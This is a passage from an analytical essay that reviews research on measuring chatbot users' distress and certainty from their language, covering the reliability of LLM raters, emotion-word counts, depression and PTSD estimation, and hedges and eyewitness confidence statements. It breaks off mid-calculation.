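Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, tested this at Orange Research, part of a telecoms company. They cut 15 Polish call-centre calls, 52 minutes in total, into 552 segments. Three models (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) received the audio and an accurate transcript and scored each segment four times on more than 200 metrics.

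The team summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between segments and not from differences between runs. For a single run,

ICC = (MSB − MSW) ÷ (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

and for the average of k runs,

ICC = (MSB − MSW) ÷ MSB

MSB, the mean square between segments, grows when different segments get different scores, and MSW, the mean square within segments, grows when repeated runs give the same segment different scores. The textbook method first removes any overall shift between runs from MSW, which should matter little when every run has the same instructions. With MSB at 10, MSW at 2 and four runs, the ICC is 8/16 = 0.50 for a single run and 8/10 = 0.80 for the average of the four runs.

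Averaging helps because some runs rate a segment too high and others too low, so their random errors partly cancel, though an error that every run makes remains. The error variance of an average of k runs is 1/k that of a single run, while the real differences between segments stay the same. If R is the ICC of a single run, the ICC of the average is kR ÷ (1 + (k − 1)R). The same formula applies to human raters. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), a single annotator's ratings of one quality had an ICC of 0.700, and the average of three annotators had an ICC of 0.875.

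Krzemińska and colleagues called an ICC of at least 0.90 excellent. Only 31 of 213 metrics reached that level in all three models on single runs, and 89 did when the team averaged four runs. A live warning system would probably score each message once, so the single-run figure is the relevant one. Even that figure is less encouraging than it sounds because, going by the ICCs for individual metrics, at least 17 of the 31 are counts or lengths, such as the number of words or questions, which ordinary software can compute exactly. Some of the others show that reliability depends heavily on what the rater has to judge.

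| Metric, single run | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How positive or negative the emotion is (valence) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| User's frustration | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Change in valence since the previous turn | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.25 |
| Neuroticism, a personality trait | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The third row matters most for a monitor meant to detect when someone becomes upset. Valence scores are highly repeatable, but scores for the change in valence are barely repeatable. Subtracting one score from another removes what the two turns have in common and keeps the errors of both. If the scores vary equally at both turns, the reliability of the difference is (R − r) ÷ (1 − r), where R is the reliability of a single score and r is the correlation between neighbouring turns. With R at 0.92 and r at 0.90, the result is 0.20. The models also had to do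 the subtraction themselves, which may have added mistakes.

Repeatability doesn't show that a score is accurate. GPT-4o audio gave almost exactly the same neuroticism scores every time, but the calls lasted only three and a half minutes on average, and nobody compared the scores with a personality test. Two models can also each score consistently and still disagree with each other. Only nine of the 31 metrics had nearly the same values in every pair of models.

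The sample is small and consists of phone calls, so the figures may not hold for typed conversations. Some columns in the paper's tables also appear to be mislabeled. In one summary, the numbers listed for GPT-4o's averaged runs match those given elsewhere in the paper for Gemini 2.0 Flash's single runs, which makes it look as if averaging made GPT-4o worse.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may well score the same text more consistently. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 126 metrics had excellent reliability on single runs, compared with 46 for its predecessor. But the average ICC for metrics related to personalisation fell from 0.98 to 0.85 between the same two versions, so an operator would have to repeat the reliability test after every update.

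Most evidence on later models measures how well they agree with one another or with human raters. In *Stable Personas* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro rated signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 3,473 conversations written by language models, and agreed with one another at an ICC of 0.90. The paper warns that this agreement may come from shared biases. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) compared Gemini 3.5 Flash with human raters on 450 utterances and found an average ICC of 0.74 across nine emotions, with 0.75 for anxiety and 0.66 for depression. These figures don't measure how much a model's own ratings would change on a second run.

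Averaging several runs before testing accuracy can also make a rater look better than it will be in use. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) averages LLM estimates of anxiety and depression over three runs, then correlates the mean with scores on a standard questionnaire. A single run will usually do somewhat worse.

### Correct scores for the wrong reasons

An LLM's ratings can be consistent and agree with human ratings without measuring what the rubric names. Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that an LLM may reach the right label through a shortcut, a feature of the wording that usually accompanies what is being measured. Agreement with human coders cannot expose a shortcut if the humans use it too. Pita's best example is a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates.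 Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both had treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although negative words weakly predicted attraction in these conversations.

Similarly, a model and a human coder might both take the treasurer's "are you sure?" as a sign of careful checking, even though the wrong answer went into the handbook.

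Pita's other objection is that the prompt is part of the measuring instrument, so changing it can change the scores. In one study of moral language, a model applied the label "authority" 96 per cent more often than human coders. After the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, the model applied the label to the same texts 38 per cent less often than the humans. A company that improved its rubric between March and April could see its distress score fall by that much even if its users felt no different.

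The errors may also depend on who is speaking. Pita describes work by Ashwin and colleagues, who had LLMs code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. The errors varied with the interviewees' characteristics for 10 of the 19 codes. A model the researchers trained on human-coded interviews showed this pattern for only one code, which is a reason to pay for labelled data.

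Pita proposes splitting each concept into small yes-or-no questions, having the model quote the words that justify each answer, and combining the answers by a published rule. For the treasurer, the questions might be whether the user states a belief of their own, whether they question the chatbot's answer and whether they then accept it. An auditor could see which question decided the score, which would be an improvement on a single unexplained number. But Pita fits the rule's weights to human codes, so a mistake shared by the coders and the model could end up in the rule. As a safeguard, Pita proposes that a researcher compare the weights with what the theory of the concept predicts, which requires a theory detailed enough to predict them. Pita leaves a full demonstration to a later paper.

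## Measuring distress from language

Human coders can judge only how distressed a text sounds, so researchers who want to check a language score against writers' own reports of their feelings often use experience sampling. Participants answer a few questions about their emotions several times a day for a week or more, and the researchers match each answer to what the person wrote or said at about that time.

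To find out whether a score follows one person's ups and downs, researchers first remove that person's habits:

deviation = score at this moment − that person's average score

The next step is to test whether these deviations are associated with changes in the same person's reported feelings. The within-person figures below are standardised, so they are roughly comparable to correlations.

### Emotion words in posts and conversations

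Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into…*, combined four experience-sampling studies of young adults who used Facebook. Participants' reports of how they felt during the day and the emotion words in their posts did not predict each other. However, judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were consistently predicted how the writers felt, so the posts contained information about feelings that counting words missed.

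Analyzing more conversations may not make up for a weak score. When Kross and colleagues simulated larger and larger numbers of observations, statistically significant relationships appeared, but in three of the six models the relationship ran in the opposite direction from what theory predicts. A company with millions of conversations could therefore be very confident of a pattern that has little to do with distress.

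Sun and colleagues (2020), in *The Language of Well-Being*, ran a similar test on everyday speech. Their main analysis covered 185 students at an American university who wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes. Four times a day, the students also rated their emotions during a particular hour. Assistants transcribed what each student said, and the team ran LIWC on the words from the three hours around each rating. This gave 1,579 pairs of ratings and transcripts, averaging 177 words per transcript.

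None of LIWC's scores for positive emotion, negative emotion, anxiety, anger or sadness tracked the students' own ratings, either within or between persons. Changing the rules for which recordings to include did not change the within-person result. The team estimated that the study had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting within-person effects of about 0.12, so it could have missed a weaker link, though one that weak would be of little use for monitoring individuals.

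To check whether the students' ratings were poor measures of emotion, Sun and colleagues had other assistants listen to about three minutes of recordings from each hour and rate the student's emotions. Their ratings agreed with the students' at 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion, so the self-reports captured something that outsiders could notice. But the listeners did much worse on negative emotion, the kind that matters for a distress monitor, even though they could hear tone of voice, which a chat log does not contain.

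The team suggests that another problem, besides misread words, is that much everyday talk is mundane. People order food and arrange when to meet, and they convey feelings through their voices and faces as well as their words. Asking a chatbot to shorten a paragraph is about as mundane as ordering food, and the user has even less reason to mention a mood.

Some features of speech were related to the students' feelings. Students felt more positive when they talked more (0.20) and when they used more words about other people, and less positive when they talked about mathematics. These links probably reflect what the students were doing at the time. A monitor that learned the link with mathematics would treat homework questions as signs of unhappiness.

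### Typed words and typing dynamics

Text typed on a phone is closer to a chatbot prompt. In *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language*, Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues (2022) studied 60 Dutch speakers, most in their early twenties, who rated their emotions up to ten times a day for two weeks. A custom keyboard recorded what they typed and how they typed it, such as their speed, how long they pressed each key and how they used backspace. The team compared each rating with everything the person typed within half an hour of it, before or after. Participants also made voice recordings, which the team analysed for words and sound.

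The team reported how well each source of language predicted emotions in data that it had kept out of the training:

predictive R² = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the ratings)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than always guessing the average scores 0. A negative value means the predictions are worse than that guess.

| Source | Size of significant correlations with momentary emotion | Predictive R², depending on the emotion |
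|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Sound of the voice | 0.11 to 0.23 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| Typed words | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.01 |
| Typing dynamics | 0.05 to 0.10 | about 0 to 0.01 |

Typed text barely predicted emotions. Even with a correlation of 0.10, the top of the range, someone in the upper half on the language measure has only about a 53 per cent chance of being in the upper half on the emotion. After correction for multiple tests, no category of emotion words in typed text correlated significantly with any emotion, and the only significant features were the number of words and the use of "I". Participants typed more when they felt angry, stressed or generally worse, and used "I" more when they felt stressed or generally worse.

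The typing dynamics were no better. People typed fewer characters and made fewer entries when they felt good, and their key presses were shorter when they felt more alert. Typing speed and backspaces had no significant link with any emotion, and none of the dynamics tracked anxiety, sadness or stress. Adding the typing data to the speech data did not improve the predictions.

Some labels in the paper's summary of typed words appear to be off by one row, since it lists negative emotion words as 3.5 per cent of the text and positive ones as 0.1 per cent. This hardly affects the conclusion, because no category in the affected rows had a significant correlation.

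Length is hard to use as a sign of a user's state because the results go in opposite directions. In the American recordings, students felt better when they talked more than usual, whereas the Dutch speakers typed more than usual when they felt worse. People who talk a lot are often in good company, but they may send many messages because something has gone wrong. The link between length and mood therefore needs to be checked separately in each setting, including chatbots.

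### Writing about an experience on request

Spoken words may have done better than typed ones in this study because of the instructions. After each survey, participants had to talk for about a minute about what they had done and how it had made them feel, whereas the typed words came from whatever they wrote on their phones.

Other studies that asked people to describe their experiences have also found links between emotion words and feelings. Tov, Ng and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Well-Being via Computerized Content Analysis of Brief Diary Entries*, had 206 students in Singapore write about one good and one bad event every night for three weeks. The entries averaged only nine words per event, so the team pooled each student's entries into roughly 350 words. Students who used more negative emotion words reported more sadness and more anger on an average day (a correlation of 0.32 for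 each). The correlation with stress was 0.09 and not significant.

In a second study, 139 students wrote twice a week for eight weeks, and the correlations were 0.21 for sadness, 0.30 for anger and 0.22 for stress. Because the team pooled the entries, these figures compare students with one another and do not show whether a student's language became more negative on a bad day. The lists for specific emotions were also less reliable than their names suggest, as sadness words barely correlated with sadness in either study (0.05 and 0.08).

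*The words of our inner worlds* (Strid, Tuominen and colleagues, 2026) provides some within-person evidence. On evenings over about two weeks, 152 people in Britain and Australia let their minds wander for ten minutes, wrote down everything that had gone through their heads and rated how positive and negative they had felt. LIWC's emotion scores were associated with these ratings both within and between persons. The p-values were below 0.001, which is good evidence of a link but not a measure of its strength.

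Participants who scored worse on questionnaires about anxiety, depression and negative mood, which they completed before the diaries began, used more negative words in their mind-wandering reports. The average was 2.3 negative-tone words per hundred, and someone one standard deviation higher in ill-being would be expected to use about 2.8. In 1,781 dream reports, the team found a link only for anxiety words, and it was no longer significant once they dropped reports shorter than 25 words.

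The link between language and distress can be weak even when people write about whatever is on their minds. *Natural emotion vocabularies as windows on distress and well-being* (Vine, Boyd and Pennebaker, 2020) analysed stream-of-consciousness essays by 1,567 students, measuring how many different negative emotion words each student used relative to essay length. This variety correlated at 0.19 with negative mood just before writing and at 0.11 with symptoms of depression. The correlation with depression disappeared after controlling for general vocabulary and overall emotional tone. Scores from repeated essays by the same student correlated at only 0.18. Vine and colleagues note that the exercise requires some introspection, which could have increased the number of emotion words.

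The table compares the studies that used LIWC's percentage scores.

| | People described an experience on request | People spoke or wrote as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Carlier and colleagues: significant correlations of 0.11 to 0.25 within persons | Sun and colleagues: no link between emotion words and self-reports |
| Writing | Tov and colleagues: up to 0.32 between persons; Strid and colleagues: links within and between persons | Kross and colleagues: no link; Carlier and colleagues: no link for emotion words |

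People asked to describe an experience write about themselves, so "worried" in a diary probably refers to the writer's own worry. In ordinary messages, the same word may describe a friend or be part of a polite opening. This explanation fits all four cells of the table but is unproven. The studies differ in language, length of text and version of LIWC, and none randomly assigned people to describe their feelings or write as usual. Still, an operator should not cite a diary study as evidence that a word count will work on ordinary prompts.

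### Telling trauma from general unhappiness

Human judges could recognise feelings in Facebook posts that word counts missed, so a large language model (LLM) that takes context into account might as well. But much of the recent research on such models tests them against symptoms of a disorder. Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, studied post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 1,437 people who had taken part in the response to the 9/11 attacks in New York. Participants spoke their answers to on-screen questions about their lives and the effects of 9/11. Eleven LLMs then estimated the severity of each person's PTSD from a transcript, and the team compared the estimates with results from a standard 17-item questionnaire.

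People with severe PTSD also tend to feel bad in general, so an LLM could get a good correlation by detecting any sort of unhappiness. To test discriminant validity, the team used a second questionnaire on general negative affect, the tendency to feel emotions such as fear and irritability. In total, 705 participants had completed both questionnaires.

| | PTSD questionnaire | General negative affect |
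|---|---|---|
| LLM's estimate of PTSD | 0.634 | 0.384 |
| PTSD questionnaire | – | 0.498 |

The LLM's estimates were more closely related to PTSD than to general negative affect, and the difference was statistically significant. They were also less closely related to negative affect than the PTSD questionnaire was.

A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures would be related among people with the same score on a third. If x is the LLM's estimate, y the PTSD questionnaire and z negative affect, then

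partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) ÷ √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Here the numerator is 0.634 − 0.384 × 0.498 = 0.443 and the denominator is 0.801, which gives 0.553. So most of the relationship with PTSD remains among people who are equally unhappy in general. Swapping PTSD and negative affect in the formula gives about 0.10, so the LLM's estimates are only weakly related to general unhappiness once PTSD is held constant.

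Related disorders were harder to separate. GPT-5's PTSD estimates identified people with a clinician's diagnosis of PTSD with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for depression and 0.64 for anxiety. Some of this overlap is real, because people often have more than one of these conditions, but an operator could not be sure which one a high score reflected. The estimates had almost no correlation with alcohol problems (0.005), but this is limited evidence that they are specific to PTSD, because alcohol use is much easier to distinguish from PTSD than depression is.

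The 0.634 is also higher than in other comparisons in the paper, where GPT-5's estimates correlated with the PTSD questionnaire at between 0.44 and 0.59, depending on the prompt and the participants. The 0.59 comes from 187 interviews that two graduate students in clinical psychology also rated. The students agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96, but their ratings correlated at only 0.44 with the questionnaire. They had practised together and met regularly to discuss differences, which may have taught them to make the same mistakes.

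The questionnaire is also an imperfect criterion, because the interviews seem to contain a little information that it missed. GPT-5's estimates helped predict participants' PTSD scores at their next visit, about a year later, even after the team accounted for their current scores (partial r = 0.13). One of the researchers holds shares in a start-up that uses language to diagnose mental health problems.

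Models newer than GPT-5 may well be more accurate, but they would still need a separate test on people who have not recently answered questions about a traumatic event.

### Depression scores from a mental-health chatbot

*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations between people and Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. All seven researchers work for Slingshot AI and own equity in it, and the company has a commercial interest in this kind of monitoring. Neither the conversations nor the code is public.

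The team took 3,953 users who had completed the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, before they first talked to Ash. It adapted an open language model, Qwen 3.5 27B, to estimate each user's PHQ-9 score from their first week of conversation. The final training set contained 3,111 users with real scores and 2,413 whose scores other models had estimated. One of those models was Claude Opus 4.6, and the team kept only its low estimates because few of the real scores were low.

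For 422 users held out of training, the estimates correlated with the questionnaire at 0.67 and were off by about four points on average. They separated users at or above the usual clinical cut-off of 10 from those below it with an AUC of 0.88. Tieleman and colleagues list earlier correlations of 0.29 for text messages and 0.36 to 0.39 for Facebook posts, though the 0.39 applied only to White participants. They caution that the studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is what one would expect if people discuss their symptoms more openly with a mental-health chatbot.

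The model was less accurate for users with few symptoms. At the cut-off of 10, it flagged 92 per cent of the users who scored 10 or more (a sensitivity of 0.92), but also 36 per cent of those who scored below 10 (a specificity of 0.64). About 91 per cent of its flags were correct, largely because most users were at or above the cut-off (81.8 per cent in the full sample). Flagging every user would have been correct about 80 per cent of the time.

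In a population of 1,000 users where only 100 score above the cut-off, the model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would correctly flag 92 of those 100 and wrongly flag 324 of the other 900. Only about 22 per cent of its flags would be correct.

| Severity on the PHQ-9 | Users tested | Placed in the right band | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (0–4) | 29 | 3% | 6.4 |
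| Mild (5–9) | 54 | 57% | 3.1 |
| Moderate (10–14) | 92 | 50% | 3.4 |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 120 | 45% | 3.1 |
| Severe (20–27) | 127 | 40% | 5.0 |

The model correctly classified one of the 29 users with minimal symptoms. Its training data came mainly from people with much higher scores, and its estimates tended towards the middle of the scale, so it also underestimated the most severe cases. Users of a general-purpose chatbot are likely to include many more people with minimal symptoms, the group for which the model did worst.

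Part of the error may come from the questionnaires. The team had another LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, search 750 transcripts for statements that contradicted the user's answers, such as a complaint about insomnia from someone who had reported no trouble sleeping. It found contradictions in 10 per cent of the transcripts and in a third of those from users with minimal scores. Some of these users may have been more depressed than they reported. But the audit relied on an LLM's judgement, so it is weak evidence that the model was right where it disagreed with the questionnaires.

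The model's input also included Ash's side of the conversation. If Ash responded to a user as though they were severely depressed, the model could have used that response as a clue. The paper cites research by Burdisso and colleagues showing that many models for detecting depression in interviews got their accuracy from the interviewer's prompts. None of the versions that Tieleman and colleagues compared used the user's messages alone, so the contribution of Ash's replies is unknown.

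### Lasting severity and momentary distress

The abstract of the Ash paper presents the results as support for "passive depression monitoring without self-report". Monitoring means following a person over time, but the study used only one questionnaire per user, completed before the conversations began. The researchers acknowledge later in the paper that alerts about worsening symptoms would first need validation against changes within users. They also note that clinicians generally regard a five-point change as meaningful, which is close to the model's average error of 3.98 points for a single estimate. If the errors in two estimates were independent, the average error in their difference would be about √2 × 3.98 = 5.6 points. Errors that affect both estimates equally would cancel out, so the real figure could be lower.

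A measure of lasting severity can miss momentary distress. A charity treasurer who has been depressed for months could score high all week while staying calm about donation records, and a usually cheerful one could score low despite panicking ten minutes before the handbook is due. To catch moments when distress might stop the treasurer from checking an answer, a monitor has to detect the panic. Lasting severity would be more relevant to emotional dependence, if it turns out to predict it.

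The Dutch typing study is the closest evidence on momentary distress in ordinary chatbot use, and its correlations of 0.10 or less are far too weak for judging individuals. An LLM rater would probably do better than word counts, given how much the human judges could tell from Facebook posts. But the LLMs in the PTSD and Ash studies had a whole interview or up to a week of conversation, much of it about the person's own life, while a typical prompt is a sentence or two about something else.

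A chatbot company could test whether an LLM can track distress from users' messages. It could ask consenting users at random moments how distressed they feel, have an LLM score their most recent messages without seeing the answers, and check whether the two measures rise and fall together in the same person. The participants would have to include people who came for help with tasks such as recipes and spreadsheets. People seeking emotional support are more likely to write about their feelings, as people do in diaries and to mental-health chatbots, so testing only them would make distress easier to detect than it is in ordinary use.

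## Measuring certainty from language

A sentence such as "it's definitely three years" involves three kinds of certainty. **Felt certainty** is how sure the writer is. **Expressed certainty** is how sure the writer chooses to sound. **Warranted certainty** is how sure the writer should be, given their evidence. Suppose the charity treasurer half-remembers the rule about donation records, types that sentence to end the discussion, and is wrong. The treasurer's felt certainty is moderate, their expressed certainty is high, and their warranted certainty is low.

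A program that scores text can work only from the certainty users express. An operator who wants to know whether users doubt an answer needs to know how certain they feel, and whether they should doubt it depends on how much certainty is warranted.

In *Assessing Self-awareness and Transparency when Classifying a Speaker's Level of Certainty*, Pon-Barry and Shieber labelled spoken answers separately for correctness, the speaker's self-reported certainty and how certain the speaker sounded to listeners. In the 600 answers analysed in *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech* (2011), speakers' and listeners' certainty ratings correlated at only 0.42. Listeners overestimated the speaker's certainty by more than one unit in 41 per cent of cases and underestimated it by more than one unit in 8 per cent.

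Reading speech as typed text may also change how certain the speaker seems. In *Um, er* (2016), 28 participants heard an interview extract and read a typed transcript of one, and all of them rated the audio as more certain. The comparison did not include the speaker's own rating, so it cannot show which impression was more accurate.

Expressed certainty can also grow while the evidence stays the same. Greenspan, Lyman and Heaton (2024) note in *Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing* that mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to the wrongful conviction in over 900 of the more than 3,300 exonerations in an American registry. In nearly all these cases, a witness told the court they were highly confident, but in most known cases of this kind, the witness had been less confident at the original line-up.

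### Ambiguous markers

Linguists call words that weaken a claim "hedges" and words that strengthen it "boosters." Most measures of certainty count these and a few related markers, but people also use all of them for purposes other than expressing certainty or doubt.

| Marker | Usual reading | Another use |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges ("perhaps", "maybe") | The writer is unsure | Politeness: "Perhaps you could check the date?" |
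| Boosters ("definitely", "clearly") | The writer is sure | Reassurance: "I'll definitely check it, don't worry" |
| Modal verbs ("must", "could") | How likely something is | Duties and requests: "We must keep receipts", "Could you shorten this?" |
| "I think" | A weakened claim | A firm opinion: "I think that's a terrible idea" |
| Absolutist words ("never", "everyone") | No exceptions | Exaggeration and greetings: "You never listen", "Hello everyone" |

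Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, tested how often such words cause a keyword list to misclassify sentences. The list flagged 547 sentences from interviews with the investor Ray Dalio as certain. An LLM, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, classified 223 of them (41 per cent) differently, labelling 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral. In one sentence, Dalio said he could be "never absolutely totally confident", and the list counted "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty. It also counted "certain" in "a certain body", where the word means "particular".

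The 41 per cent measures disagreement between two programs, because nobody asked Dalio how sure he was and no human coder checked the labels. The prompt also made "neutral" the LLM's default when in doubt, which probably accounts for some of the 88. Some of its other labels are debatable. For example, it labelled a sentence beginning "I think the technology war is the most important war" as hedged, but Dalio may have been entirely convinced.

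Chen's best-known result is less useful. In the speech of four public figures, monthly scores for negative words and emphatic words correlated at 0.72 to 0.93. But the formula multiplies each word rate by the number of interviews that month, so months with more interviews tend to score higher on both.

### Scores checked against readers

Rocklage and colleagues published the Certainty Lexicon in 2023, which scores words and phrases from 0 (very uncertain) to 9 (very certain). Conversational Featurizer is a program that uses the lexicon. According to its documentation, *Certainty*, it averages the scores of all the phrases it finds in a message. If one phrase contains another, it counts only the longer one. "I'm confident that she is on her way" scores 8.4 and "I'm not too sure" scores 0.7. Scoring whole phrases avoids some of the mistakes that Chen found, since "not too sure" need not count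 as "sure".

If the program finds no match, it returns 4.5, which it treats as neutral. The documentation's example is "My name is Emily", even though people are rarely unsure of their own name. People usually state what they are sure of without mentioning certainty. In nine studies with 2,784 participants, Teigen and Juanchich (2024) found that readers often judged claims marked as certain to be less credible than the same claims stated plainly.

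Conversational Featurizer defines certainty as a person's "subjective sense of confidence or conviction", or how certain the person feels. To support interpreting its scores this way, researchers would have to compare them with the message writers' ratings of their own certainty. Comparing the scores with readers' impressions could only support using the scores to measure how certain the writers sound.

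Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, compared hedge counts with readers' judgments of certainty. Trained annotators read 1,551 scientific findings from news stories and paper abstracts and rated how certain each sounded on a six-point scale. The number of hedges in a sentence correlated with these ratings at 0.55 in absolute value. The correlation wasn't higher partly because a sentence can express doubt without a hedge, as in "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship". It may be weaker in ordinary text, because the researchers chose many of the findings to include a good spread of hedging.

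They then trained SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to predict the ratings. Its predictions correlated with the annotators' ratings at 0.63 on the full test set and 0.57 on a random sample of findings, which is the better guide to ordinary use. A simpler model that used only word counts reached 0.55 and 0.44. The ratings were noisy, since agreement between annotators was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

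Pei and Jurgens also asked what each sentence was certain or uncertain about. They distinguished six aspects:

- a number
- the extent of something
- its probability
- a condition it depends on
- the authors' framing of the finding ("we suspect" or "we conclude")
- a suggestion about what to do

Doubt about probability or a suggestion made the whole sentence sound much less certain, while doubt about a number or an extent made little difference. A monitor that used only an overall score could therefore miss the treasurer's problem, which is a number. If the treasurer wrote "we have to keep them for about three years", the overall score could be high even though the number was in doubt. A score for each aspect might catch this, but it would be less dependable, because the annotators agreed less about aspects (0.57) and the model's average F1 was 0.66.

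### Scores checked against writers

Eyewitness research lets us compare the certainty people express in words with the certainty they say they feel. Greenspan and colleagues collected data from experiments in which participants picked someone from a line-up, said in their own words how confident they were and then gave a number. The team trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort the statements into low confidence (0–25 per cent), medium (26–74) and high (75–100), treating the witnesses' own numbers as the correct answers. They then tested the model on 4,541 witnesses from four other data sets.

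The model chose the right level for 71 per cent of them. When it only had to separate high confidence from the rest, it was right for 83 per cent. These percentages depend partly on the mix of witnesses, since a program that labelled every witness highly confident would be right more often if more of them were.

No program could have scored 100 per cent from the words alone. If one witness says "pretty confident" and means 80 per cent, and another says the same and means 60, any program that gives both the same label will be wrong about one of them. Greenspan and colleagues calculated the best possible accuracy as 97.5 and 99.5 per cent in the two small data sets, but only 90.4 and 85.4 per cent in the two large ones, probably because more of the witnesses there used the same words. Such differences in meaning would be more common among the millions of users of a chatbot. A bigger model may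 not help much either, since the team got similar results with OPT, which had about ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

Research on verbal probability finds the same problem with words such as "probably", which one person may use for 60 per cent and another for 80. *Confidence lexicon* (2026) reports that eyewitnesses vary considerably in what they mean by a phrase, and that the people who evaluate their statements vary in how they interpret it. But when witnesses used phrases from the study's list, the numbers they gave were distributed similarly to those other people gave when reading the same phrases. A lexicon can therefore be right about a phrase on average but wrong about a particular person. If it assigns 70 per cent to "probably", it is off by 10 points for both of the people above. Comparing each person only with their own earlier messages would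 remove this error if they used the word consistently.

People also express confidence in many ways. *Variability in verbal eyewitness confidence* (Pennekamp, Mansour and Batstone, 2024) found 781 different wordings among 1,099 identifications, which it reduced to 132 distinct statements. Small changes in grammar can also affect how confident a phrase sounds. In *Verbal expressions of confidence and doubt* (Wesson and Pulford, 2011), 96 British participants rated 30 phrases, nine of which sounded less confident in the past tense than in the present. But a treasurer who writes "I thought it was longer than that" may be politely making a firm objection rather than expressing doubt.

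RoBERTa also gives a probability for each level of confidence, from which Greenspan and colleagues calculate how vague a statement is:

entropy = − sum of p × log₂ p

The entropy is 0 if the model assigns all the probability to one level and 1.58 if all three levels are equally likely. A statement from a witness who was "completely, 100% confident" had an entropy of 0.10. Another witness didn't recognise anyone but thought it "absolutely possible" that the culprit was there. That statement got probabilities of 20, 42 and 37 per cent for the three levels, and an entropy of 1.52. A monitor could use the entropy to leave vague messages unscored, which would be better than guessing.

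The eyewitness results are probably close to a best case. The experimenters asked about confidence directly, and many witnesses answered with a number ("I am 100% sure"). Chatbot users are seldom asked how confident they are and seldom give a number, and they often give reasons along with their doubts. Greenspan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people misread witnesses' confidence more often when the witnesses explained it, for example by saying that they remembered the man's bushy eyebrows.

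### Absolutist words and distress

Absolutist words such as "always", "totally" and "never", which seem to signal certainty, are also common in the writing of distressed people. *In an Absolute State* (Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone, 2018) measured how often 19 such words appeared in posts by more than 6,400 members of 63 internet forums, after subtracting common false matches such as "not completely" and "hello everyone". The words made up 0.97 per cent of the text in control forums, which included forums for parents, students and people with cancer. The figure was 1.45 per cent in both the anxiety and the depression forums, and 1.80 per cent in forums about suicidal thoughts.

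The paper describes the differences from the control forums as enormous, at more than three standard deviations. That figure seems to come from counting each forum as a single case. Measured against the spread among individual members, the difference for anxiety and depression is about half a standard deviation, or an AUC of roughly 0.65. That may be enough to compare groups, but it is far too little to classify an individual.

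Scores on LIWC's own certainty category were also higher in the anxiety, depression and suicidal forums than in the control forums. An operator who used that category to find overconfident users could therefore flag desperate ones. Someone who writes "nothing I do ever works" might be very unsure whether to believe a chatbot's advice.

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone argue that absolutist words reflect black-and-white thinking rather than distress. Negative emotion words were about as common in forums for PTSD and schizophrenia as in forums for borderline personality disorder and eating disorders, but absolutist words were generally less common. Even if this interpretation is right, a general habit of thinking in absolutes is weak evidence of how sure someone is of a particular answer, and the study did not measure anyone's certainty.

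*Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression* (Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2026) followed 144 German speakers for two weeks. Three times a day, participants recorded themselves describing their mood and how they were coping with it, and rated how depressed they felt. Absolutist words made up 2.12 per cent of the speech of people with clinical depression and 1.60 per cent of the speech of people who had never been depressed. But when participants used more absolutist words than was usual for them in a recording with a negative tone, they reported feeling slightly less depressed at that moment. The effect was tiny, about 0.04 points on an 11-point scale for each additional percentage point of absolutist words.

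The most common word on the German list was *ganz*, which can mean "whole" or "completely" but also "quite". Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that it may often have expressed vagueness, so the list may have counted some hedges as absolutes.

### "Just to confirm, three years is right?"

Suppose the chatbot has told the treasurer to keep donation records for three years, and the treasurer replies, "Just to confirm, three years is right?" The message expresses mild doubt, but the treasurer may be fairly sure that the chatbot is wrong, having found a longer period on the regulator's website, and be testing it. Or the treasurer may have looked nothing up, be fairly sure that the chatbot is right, and want a yes before pasting the answer into the handbook.

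The words are identical, so an LLM rater that sees only this message cannot tell the two apart. An earlier message such as "the regulator says five" would help, but only if the treasurer had typed one.

How much the message tells an operator depends on how much more often one kind of user writes it. Suppose that 30 per cent of users in this situation want approval and 70 per cent are checking carefully, and that 12 per cent of the approval seekers and 8 per cent of the checkers write such a message. The chance that its writer wants approval is then

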